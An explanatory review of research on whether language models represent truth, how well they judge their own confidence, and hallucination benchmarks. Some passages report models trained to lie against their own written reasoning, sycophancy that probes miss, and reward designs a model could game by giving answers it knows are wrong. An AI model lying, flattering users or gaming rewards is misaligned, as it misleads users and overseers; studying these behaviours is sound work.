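A direction learned from statements about cities thus changed the models' verdicts about Spanish vocabulary, which is good evidence that these models use something close to truth when they judge statements. But a direction learned from text that was likely but contained no facts also scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the smaller model. The likely statements about Spanish words were nearly always the true ones, so this experiment can't fully separate truth from likelihood.

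### Truth, popular belief and likely text

A probe that seems to detect truth might instead detect what most people believe, what text is likely, or what the model is about to say. All four usually agree, so a test needs statements on which they differ, such as popular misconceptions. The table assumes a chatbot that normally corrects the myth that bats are blind.

| Statement | True? | Widely believed? | Likely as text? | Would the chatbot say it? |
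|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is not in France | No | No | Yes | No |
| Bats are blind | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bats are blind, when the chatbot is playing someone who believes it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Marks and Tegmark found that after "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gave "France" a higher probability than any other country. In their collections of negated statements, more probable statements tended to be false. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance at separating the true statements from the false ones. Azaria and Mitchell found that OPT gave "The Earth is flat" about 18,000 times the probability of "The world is round and rotates", but their probe gave the first a 3% chance of being true and the second 62%. Likelihood alone therefore can't explain what these truth probes detect.

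It is harder to rule out that a probe detects popular belief instead of truth. Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial facts, and they acknowledge that their results can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) came closer by using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people get wrong because of misconceptions. A probe for popular belief should do badly on such questions, but the best probe on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model distinguished true answers from false ones with 83% accuracy. However, the researchers divided the answers at random between training and testing, so the probe may have been trained on other answers to the same questions, which would make the test easier.

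More recently, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared falsehoods that people of an earlier era believed with falsehoods they didn't. In the models it studied, the direction that separated these two groups was almost at right angles to the truth direction, so a statement's position on one gave little information about its position on the other. This suggests that the models represent "people once believed this" separately from "this is true". It is weaker evidence that they separate truth from what most people believe today, and the paper warns that its truth probes could still be tracking how coherent or likely a statement is.

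Even a good truth probe detects only what the model has learned, whether or not it is true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) implanted false facts in models through training or through the prompt. Standard truth probes then tended to classify the implanted falsehood as true and the original fact as false. Similarly, a person who was taught the wrong date for a battle can have a sense of what is true and still think that date is correct.

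### Searching without labels

Probes trained on labelled statements have another limit, which is that people can label only what they can already judge. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid labels by using logic instead. They turned each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Only one can be true, so they looked for a probe whose two probabilities added up to 1 without both being near 0.5:

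loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, which favor neither answer, add up to 1 but give a loss of 0.25. Before training the probe, the researchers also subtracted the average numbers for the "yes" texts from those of each "yes" text, and did the same for the "no" texts, so that the probe wouldn't just learn whether a text ended in "yes" or "no".

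Across ten sets of questions, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. In one test, the researchers tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This didn't work on most models, but it lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so in that case it clearly wasn't just detecting the answer the model was about to give.

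The method has a serious flaw, however. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of a question can satisfy the loss as well as truth does. For example, a probe could return 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no" when the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when the number is odd. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero even though the probe's output doesn't depend on which answer is true.

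This also happened when the researchers asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to each prompt. The accuracy of the unsupervised methods fell to 50%, and they often sorted the reviews by the added word instead. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the methods predicted her opinion rather than whether the review was positive. As *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains, Burns and colleagues had implicitly assumed that once they removed the difference between "yes" and "no", knowledge would be the most prominent feature left.

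This shows that logical consistency does not prove a probe has found truth, but it is not evidence that the information is missing. In Farquhar and colleagues' plots of Chinchilla's numbers, positive and negative reviews still formed separate groups within the larger "Banana" and "Shed" groups. Probes trained with labels can find a less prominent feature like this, although they have other problems.

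### Where the probes stop working

If a model represents truth in general, a probe that detects it should also work on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes on a larger LLaMA model and tested them on statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes were 72% to 83% accurate on the original statements about companies and scientific facts, but five of the six did worse than chance on the negated ones. Adding negated statements about a different topic to the training set raised accuracy only to between 53% and 63%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlated with truth in the training statements, rather than truth itself.

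Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, offer a partial explanation. They trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements like "The city of Paris is in France". The probes in layers 4 to 10 classified similar statements almost perfectly but got nearly every negated one wrong. Probes would produce this pattern if they detected how closely the two names are associated. Such a probe would mark "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false because Paris and Australia are not closely associated. By the middle layers, probes trained on the plain statements also worked on the negated ones. The explanation is only partial because Levinstein and Herrmann's results came from the last nine layers of a 60-layer model. But negation was much less of a problem with the simpler statements and larger models that Marks and Tegmark used.

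The evidence is more limited for statements that require calculation. Poulis and colleagues also tested equations such as "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13", and statements that required the model to count how many cities on a list were in Germany. The truth signal appeared only in later layers, and probes transferred much less well when judging a statement took several steps. The models, all with 9 billion parameters or fewer, had to judge each statement while reading it, without writing out any steps, so the result is weak evidence about a chatbot that works through a sum before it answers.

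The signal also varies with the task. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to tell whether a model's answers were right, using ten sets of questions. The signal was strongest at the tokens containing the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. But when a probe trained on one set was tested on another, it rarely did better than a simple measure based on the model's output probabilities, unless both sets needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) likewise found that the directions for different tasks were nearly at right angles to one another.

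Two probes can fail on each other's tasks even if the model has a shared truth direction, because each may mix the shared signal with features of its own task. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3.3-70B in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, using definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others. These probes almost completely failed to detect sycophancy, defined here as the model dropping its original answer, right or wrong, to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one, including sycophancy.

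They conclude that models have some truth directions that cover nearly everything and others that cover only one domain. This fits the mixed results better than either one universal direction or none. Evidence for the broadest directions is still limited, because the combined probe was trained on labelled examples of every kind it was tested on. Anyone who wants to use it as a lie detector most needs to know whether it would work on a new kind of falsehood.

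Most of these probes also have only two categories, so they place every statement somewhere between true and false, even one about a town that never appeared in the model's training data. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) argue that methods for probing truth rest on flawed assumptions, and they propose a probe with more than two categories.

### Having the information without using it

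Levinstein and Herrmann's most important objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate probe. They imagine an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. By betting against the uncle's advice, the investor makes excellent forecasts using only information from him. But those forecasts aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he buys shares according to his own predictions. Similarly, a probe can detect whether a statement is true from a model's numbers even if the model doesn't use that information.

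They therefore adopt three conditions for saying that a pattern of internal numbers represents truth. The pattern must carry information about truth, the model must use that information, and the pattern must be capable of being wrong. The implanted falsehoods in *Believe It or Not* are an example of the pattern being wrong. The evidence on whether models use the information is more complicated.

Li and colleagues found truth directions in a few dozen attention heads, the parts of the network that pass information between tokens, and shifted the numbers there in the "true" direction at every token. Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, scored 32.5% on TruthfulQA without the shift and 65.1% with it. The score counts both truth and informativeness, so a model can't do well by always replying "I have no comment". Too large a shift made that reply more common. Shifting the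 numbers in a LLaMA model in random directions made almost no difference, so disturbing them doesn't help by itself.

The same shift also made Alpaca worse at predicting ordinary web text, raising its average loss from 2.56 to 2.92. Pretraining rewards matching the text, including its misconceptions, so shifting a model towards truth can make its predictions worse.

Orgad and colleagues found a gap between the information inside a model and the answers it gives, without changing the model. They drew 30 answers to each question and used a probe to choose among them. If the question was about the capital of Australia, and 20 of the answers were Sydney and four were Canberra, a majority vote would choose Sydney, but a good probe could still pick Canberra. On some types of question where the model had no clear preference for the right answer, choosing with the probe raised accuracy by 30 to 40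 percentage points. There was little to gain on questions the model already got mostly right.

The evidence does not quite show that the model knew the answer and said something else. The probe learned from labelled answers to similar questions, so some of its accuracy may come from that training rather than from what the model knows. Poulis and colleagues also mention earlier work in which probes disagreed with models' answers mainly because the probes were better calibrated when the model was uncertain. A probe can make good use of a faint signal in favour of Canberra even if the model does not firmly know the answer.

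Ying and colleagues found that pushing Llama along a truth direction specific to one domain made it more confident in correct answers, while pushing it along the general direction made it slightly worse. Models may therefore use several narrow signals when they answer and make no use of the general one, even though researchers can read it. Marks and Tegmark saw large effects from directions that worked across topics, but their models had to label statements TRUE or FALSE, a task that depends directly on whether the statement is true.

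### Playing a part

The case in the table's last row, where a chatbot plays someone who believes a myth, is still difficult for probes. For *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues collected 8,916 answers from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight existing probes they tried failed to flag the falsehoods reliably, especially when the test compared right and wrong answers from the same character. Probes that work on plain statements may partly depend on something other than truth that usually accompanies it.

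Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested 31 openly available models with up to a trillion parameters. When prompts gave the models a motive to lie, all four lie detectors in the study worked better on more capable models, so this kind of signal doesn't seem to be a quirk of the small, old models in the early experiments. But the detectors that used internal numbers or output probabilities did much worse on 13 models trained to say the opposite of beliefs that appeared in their written reasoning. Only a detector that read this reasoning still worked well, with 82% accuracy, partly because Cooney had chosen models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

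Post-training may make sycophancy harder to detect. Ying and colleagues trained probes to detect ordinary truth, then tested whether the probes ranked an honest answer above a sycophantic one. They did so 74% of the time in the base model from Llama-3.3-70B's family and 62% of the time in the post-trained chatbot, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers suggest that this internal change could help explain why chatbots flatter people more than base models do, but they haven't shown that it causes the flattery.

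### How much of the classroom claim survives

Levinstein and Herrmann quote a careful version of the classroom claim that the AI researcher Murray Shanahan made in 2022. He accepted that a language model contains knowledge, but only in the way an encyclopedia does, and argued that its mechanisms "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" of the sentences it predicts. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that tracking the truth may be a good way to predict text, so it takes experiments to find out whether a model does this.

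The experiments count against Shanahan's comparison of a language model to an encyclopedia. Unlike an encyclopedia, a model processes the sentence it is given, and the numbers it computes differ between new true sentences and new false ones. When researchers change those numbers in the right direction, they also change whether the model labels a sentence true or false. It is therefore wrong to teach that a model has no information about which simple statements about familiar facts are true. The model could have this information without having beliefs in the full human sense, which Shanahan thought depended on being able to check claims against the world.

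A course could still fairly teach that chatbots don't reliably distinguish true statements from false ones. The network's internal truth signal reflects the training text, including its errors, and weakens when a statement takes several steps to check. Other influences on the next token can also outweigh it, such as the wording of the prompt, the user's stated opinion and the role the chatbot is playing. Users see only the chatbot's words, so an accurate internal signal helps them only if it changes those words.

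Bergstrom and West, who use the word "bullshit" for what chatbots write, say that chatbots can't lie because they don't know the truth. The probes make that reason hard to defend for simple facts. Michael Townsen Hicks's version, that chatbots don't care whether what they write is true, fits Orgad and colleagues' results much better. But it goes too far if it means that truth never affects what a model writes, because in Marks and Tegmark's experiment the truth signal largely determined whether the model wrote TRUE or FALSE.

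## Can a language model tell when it is likely to be wrong?

A model can contain information about whether "Paris is in France" is true and still be bad at estimating whether its own answers are right. Runestone Academy tells learners that language models have no built-in way to separate what they have learned from plausible inventions. Researchers test claims like this by getting a confidence score for each of a model's answers and comparing the scores with how often the answers are right. This comparison can measure both calibration and discrimination, and a model can be good at one without being good at the other.

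### Calibration and discrimination

When a calibrated chatbot gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. If a chatbot gives 100 answers with 80% confidence in each and gets 60 right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Now suppose the chatbot gives the same answers but reports 60% confidence in each one. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user find the 40 wrong answers. For that, the chatbot needs discrimination, which means giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. All four invented chatbots in the table get 60 of 100 answers right.

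| Confidence the chatbot gives | Expected calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for every answer | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 60% for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 90% for 50 answers (45 right), 30% for the other 50 (15 right) | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| 98% for the first 50 answers, 70% for the other 50 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.23 |

Researchers calculate the expected calibration error by sorting the answers by confidence and dividing them into groups, often ten of equal size. For each group they take the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers, then average the gaps. The last chatbot has two groups, with gaps of 0.98 − 0.90 = 0.08 and 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, so its error is 0.24.

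The discrimination score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. The Brier score, which combines both skills, is the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better.

The last chatbot is overconfident in all its answers, but it is still more confident in its better ones. A developer could correct the overconfidence by treating "98%" as 90% and "70%" as 30%. Adjusting the first chatbot's percentages in this way would not help anyone find its mistakes. Overconfidence alone is therefore not evidence that a model can't tell when it is likely to be wrong.

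### Base models judging their own answers

Much of the later research builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The Anthropic researchers studied models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Most of their experiments used base models, which are trained only to predict the next word.

The researchers began with multiple-choice questions and measured the probability that a model gave to each answer's letter, such as "(B)". The largest models were well calibrated, even on the popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA. Calibration generally improved with model size and when the prompt included a few worked examples. But it became much worse when the last option was replaced with "none of the above", because deciding whether any listed answer is right is harder than comparing the answers. Even the largest model seemed biased against choosing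 that option.

In the next experiment, a model wrote its own answer to a question. The researchers then prompted it again with the question and the answer, and measured the probability it gave to "True" rather than "False". Without examples in the prompt, this probability stayed close to 50% for most answers and was poorly calibrated. With 20 examples, it was reasonably calibrated, and the answers that the largest model rated above 50% were right far more often than its answers overall.

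Models judged their own answers less accurately than answers written by people, perhaps because a model's own mistakes are the ones it rates as plausible. Showing the model several of its answers at once helped. For example, a model judging whether James Monroe was the third president of the United States could compare that answer with a list of its other attempts that includes Thomas Jefferson twice. This helped less with computer programs and worked mathematics than with short answers.

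Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether a model could predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers from the model and calculated the share that were correct. They then added an extra output to the model and trained the model to predict that share before it wrote any answer. The table gives discrimination scores for the 52-billion-parameter model.

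| Type of question | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, stories and programming |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Completing a story | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing short programs | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School mathematics | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The ability to predict whether an answer would be right partly carried over to new kinds of question, but the confidence levels were often inaccurate there. A model trained only on trivia was mostly underconfident on other kinds of question. Its confidence rose when the researchers added a helpful document to a trivia question or a useful hint to a mathematics problem, although it had been trained only on questions without such help.

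Kadavath and colleagues tested whether a model predicts its own successes by judging what it knows or only by judging which questions are hard in general. They compared two models of similar ability that had learned from different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. The difference was small, so general difficulty may explain much of a model's ability to predict its successes, but probably not all of it.

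Pretraining rewards probabilities that match the frequencies in the text, so it makes sense that a base model can be calibrated. For multiple-choice questions followed by their answers, this means giving a probability of about 70% to options that turn out to be the answer 70% of the time. The next-word explanation therefore gives a reason to expect some awareness of uncertainty.

### What post-training did to confidence

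OpenAI's GPT-4 Technical Report of March 2023 contains the best-known comparison of a model's calibration before and after post-training. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the base model had an expected calibration error of 0.007. The post-trained model, which was the one people used, had an error of 0.074, about ten times as high.

Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same thing on a smaller scale. Their models looked badly miscalibrated after RLHF, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. With two options, that setting turns a probability of 99% into 86% and one of 90% into 71%. Changing the temperature never reorders the options, so the fix suggests that RLHF had exaggerated the models' preferences without erasing the information in them. The researchers cautioned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that changing the temperature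 couldn't undo.

Developers have since begun using reinforcement learning much more. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), almost all successful uses of it to teach reasoning score an answer only as right or wrong, which often makes calibration worse and can increase the number of wrong answers. A confident guess earns the same reward as a hesitant one that reaches the same answer.

GPT-4's probabilities predicted its accuracy very well when it had been trained only to predict text, but less well after OpenAI trained it to be a helpful assistant. So a course that attributes chatbots' misplaced confidence to next-word prediction is partly wrong about the cause.

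### Four ways to read a model's confidence

These experiments mostly used token probabilities, which are the most direct measure but work best when each answer is a single token. In free text, the probability of one answer is split among wordings such as "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", so a low probability may reflect uncertainty about the wording rather than the answer. If a chatbot has just written "so the total is 42" in its reasoning, it will give "42" a very high probability as its final answer even if the reasoning contains a mistake. Most people who use a chatbot never see these probabilities.

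Users can instead ask the chatbot to state its confidence as a percentage. The chatbot writes "80%" the same way it writes any other text, so the figure need not match the underlying token probabilities. This can be an advantage when post-training has distorted those probabilities. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues reported in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) that for chatbots trained with RLHF, stated percentages were usually better calibrated than token probabilities, often with about half the calibration error. They tested short factual questions, and stated confidence is much less reliable on long tasks.

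A third method is to ask the same question many times. If seven of ten answers are "Canberra" and three are "Sydney", the agreement suggests a confidence of about 70% in "Canberra". Before counting, software has to group answers that mean the same thing. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford described a way to do this in *Nature* in 2024 and used the spread of meanings to detect answers that a model was making up arbitrarily. The method takes several times as much computing as a single answer, and it misses mistakes that a model makes consistently.

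Disagreement among a model's answers can also mislead. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of asking a model to name a composite number (a product of two smaller whole numbers) between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers at random would rarely repeat itself, but about three-quarters of its answers would be right.

The fourth method, a probe, may fail on kinds of question it wasn't trained on. It also needs access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give to chatbot users. Ordinary users can therefore only ask the chatbot for its confidence as a percentage or ask the same question again in a new conversation. Unlike the percentage, asking again doesn't depend on the chatbot's own description of its confidence.

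### Paying a model to be honest about its doubts

Developers could also change what reinforcement learning rewards. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the model writes its reasoning, an answer and a confidence, and the score combines correctness with the Brier score. *RL-ARC* (2026), a follow-up, states the formula, which can be written as:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right:

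| Confidence the model states | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.32 |
| 60% | 0.36 |
| 40% | 0.32 |

A model gets the highest average score by stating its actual chance of being right. That score is the square of the chance, which is 0.36 at 60% and 0.81 at 90%, so the model also scores higher by finding better answers.

Both parts of the formula matter because a model rewarded only on the Brier part could get a perfect score by giving absurd answers and stating 0% confidence in them. With the full formula, that strategy earns 0, which is less than any honest attempt with some chance of success.

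*Beyond Binary Rewards* proves that the same holds for other ways of scoring confidence if they reward honesty and limit the penalty. Without a limit, a model can sometimes score higher by giving an answer it knows is wrong. For example, if the confidence part of the score were the logarithm of the probability given to the actual result, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, honestly reported as 50%, would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would score 0 by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating 0% confidence.

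In the experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse and the new reward made it better. *RL-ARC* extends the method to use confidence stated during the reasoning as well as at the end. Its stated aim is to improve calibration "without substantially sacrificing accuracy", so researchers still think better calibration might reduce accuracy. The results show that overconfidence comes partly from the rewards developers choose. If a model could only string likely words together and had no usable information about its own reliability, no reward could teach it to report that reliability.

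### Predicting success on longer tasks

Chatbots increasingly act as agents, which carry out tasks with many steps, such as fixing a bug in a program. Before handing over such a task, a person needs to know whether the agent will succeed, but models have been poor at predicting this.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident. Most could still predict better than chance which tasks they would complete and which they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although successive Claude models did improve. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they progressed, and models that write out their reasoning did no better than other models.

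In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents estimated the chance of success after the work was finished, when they could inspect the result. In the worst case, a Gemini model predicted a 77% success rate when the real rate was 22%. Telling the agents to look for bugs, rather than just judge whether the work was right, tended to give the best calibration, but they were still overconfident.

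Such a gap leads to bad decisions even if the agent reasons sensibly from its estimate. If a successful job earns $100 and a failed one costs $100, an agent that expects to succeed 77% of the time will accept, expecting to make $54 per job on average. If it actually succeeds 22% of the time, it loses $56 per job on average. When Barkan and colleagues gave models tasks on which failure was costly, the models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates, but the estimates were too high. After seeing their own failures in the prompt, some models lowered their estimates and chose much better, while others didn't.

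These results are for models from 2025 and early 2026. Agents now complete far longer tasks, so any particular success rate is out of date. Their forecasts may not have improved, though, since Barkan and colleagues found that more capable models usually weren't better at predicting their own success.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Researchers have also found part of the mechanism that makes a chatbot say "I don't know". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays, and then asked the same question about Michael Batkin, a name they had made up. The model answered "basketball" for Jordan and declined to answer for Batkin.

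The researchers found that the model declines to answer by default. When a user asks a question, a group of features that promote "I can't answer" becomes active. Other features respond to familiar people and things, and they suppress the first group. "Michael Jordan" activates them strongly, so the model answers, but "Michael Batkin" doesn't, so the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer in the question about Batkin, the model claimed that he plays chess.

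In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Javier Ferrando and colleagues found something similar in Google's Gemma 2 models. Some features were active for films, cities, songs and athletes that the model could recall facts about, and others for names it couldn't. The researchers could make a chatbot refuse questions about familiar names by strengthening the second kind, or invent details about unfamiliar names by strengthening the first. They had found these features in the base model, but the features also controlled refusals in the post-trained chatbot. This suggests that pretraining produced a signal for whether a name is familiar, and that post-training connected this signal to refusing to answer.

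The mechanism goes wrong because the model can recognize a name without knowing the particular fact it is asked for. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper he didn't write. It declined when asked the same about a less famous researcher. They suggest that Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the model's default of declining to answer, even though it had no correct title to give.

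Runestone Academy's claim that models have no built-in mechanism of this kind is therefore wrong, at least for these models, which have a crude one. It would protect users most when they ask about something completely obscure, and least when they ask for an obscure fact about something famous.

### How often leading models guess

The most current evidence on how often chatbots decline to answer comes from AA-Omniscience, a test run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version had 6,000 difficult factual questions on subjects including law, health, business and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The current version has 3,000, all private (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*). Models get one attempt at each question and can't search the web.

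The instructions tell the model to give just the answer, or to be clear that it doesn't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". Another model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is then:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly among those it fails to answer correctly, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of its answers are false.

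Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that in late October it was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

The company also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Together with the other published figures, it shows roughly how many of every 100 questions a model got right, got wrong or left unanswered. The numbers for the two Claude models are estimates calculated this way, using the accuracy and net score for Claude Fable 5.1 in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

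| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partly correct or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% |

Claude Opus 5.5 answered about 17% of the questions incorrectly. Fable 5.1 got the most right of the four but also guessed the most, so higher accuracy doesn't make a model better at declining questions it can't answer. Jackson and colleagues had found the same a year earlier, when GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, got only 16% right but had a hallucination rate of 26%.

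All the 2026 figures come from the models' highest effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers. This setting is called "max" for the OpenAI and Anthropic models and "high" for the two Gemini models, but the labels don't stand for equal amounts of computing. People often use lower settings, and effort greatly affects overall performance. On an index that combines nine tests, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 35 at low effort and 58 at max. The guessing rates may not apply to the same model at another setting.

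The rates also depend on the questions. In October, the company revised the test, removing questions that had become too easy and correcting unclear ones. Argon's rate was 15% on the earlier version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and 4% on the new one. GPT-6 Astra's rate fell only from 51% to 50%. A lower rate on a newer version of the test therefore doesn't show that a model has improved.

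None of this measures calibration, because the models never say how confident they are. They either answer or decline, and a reply that says it doesn't know but offers two possible names counts as declining. Whether a model answers depends partly on how sure it has to be before it will try, so two perfectly calibrated chatbots with identical knowledge can have very different hallucination rates. For example, both might have a 90% chance of being right on 60 of 100 questions and a 20% chance on the other 40, and would report those percentages accurately if asked. If one answers everything, it gets 62 right and 38 wrong, for a hallucination rate of 100%. If the other declines whenever its chance is below 50%, it gets 54 right and 6 wrong, for a rate of 13%.

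Models differ in how often they decline to answer instead of giving a false answer. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), another test of factual knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave acceptable descriptions 38.8% of the time. Llama gave false ones in 30% of cases and Gemma in 59%, because Llama declined far more often. But declining also leaves questions unanswered. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49% of the questions in that test, and a chatbot that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero without giving any useful answers.

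The best balance between answering and declining to answer depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48 on AA-Omniscience and Gemini 4 Argon scores 46. Doubling the penalty lowers Opus to about 31 and Argon to about 44.

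## Which mistakes does the next-word explanation predict correctly?

A simplified explanation can leave out most of how a machine works and still be worth teaching if it helps people predict the machine's mistakes. The next-word explanation does this fairly well, though its clearest success has little to do with invented facts.

### Likely answers are easier

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that the problem a system developed to solve affects how it behaves. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that stores thousands of seeds a year, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, which depends much less on stored food. Language models developed by predicting internet text (this kind of prediction is called "autoregression"). They should therefore do better when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood ought to make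 no difference.

One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Every coded message has exactly one correct decoding, and the same method works for every message. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answers were ordinary sentences from a news site, but only 13% when the answers were unlikely words in a scrambled order, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

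The wrong answers are even better evidence for the next-word explanation. The researchers changed one word in each ordinary sentence, and when GPT-4 decoded the altered sentences, it wrote the likely word more often than the correct one. It decoded "owl" as "own" in a question about building a bridge "of their owl", "monument" as "moment", and "a very beige responsibility" as "a very big" one. With a cipher it could barely decode, its output sometimes had nothing to do with the message, and one reply was the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

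McCoy and colleagues explain the pattern with a rule of probability:

P(answer, given the coded text) is proportional to P(coded text, given the answer) × P(answer)

Suppose a model's reading of the code favours "owl" over "own" by 9 to 1, but "own" is 1,000 times as likely to end the sentence. Multiplying these odds gives about 111 to 1 for "own". If the model read the code well enough to favour "owl" by 100,000 to 1, the result would be 100 to 1 for "owl". The likelihood of the text therefore has the most influence when a model is unsure how to do the task. The researchers don't claim that a model carries out this calculation, only that its mistakes should look as if it did.

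GPT-4 also did better on common versions of a task than on rare versions that are about equally hard:

| Task | Common version | GPT-4's accuracy | Other version | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | Shift of 3 | 76% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Form an acronym | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
| Calculate | Multiply by 9/5, add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0% |
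| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Sort numbers | Ascending order | 82% | Descending order | 80% |

A shift of 3 appears in many texts about codes because Julius Caesar used it. The common calculation is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The last row is a useful check because web pages mention ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 was about equally good at both.

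McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder for language models, not that models can't do them. They mostly used plain prompts, which don't bring out a model's best performance. In 2023, a course would have had good evidence for using the next-word explanation as they did, to predict which of two similar tasks a chatbot is more likely to get wrong.

### What remained after training for reasoning

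OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was a harder test of the idea because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to reason in writing before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the same researchers gave o1 some of the tasks GPT-4 had failed. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy.

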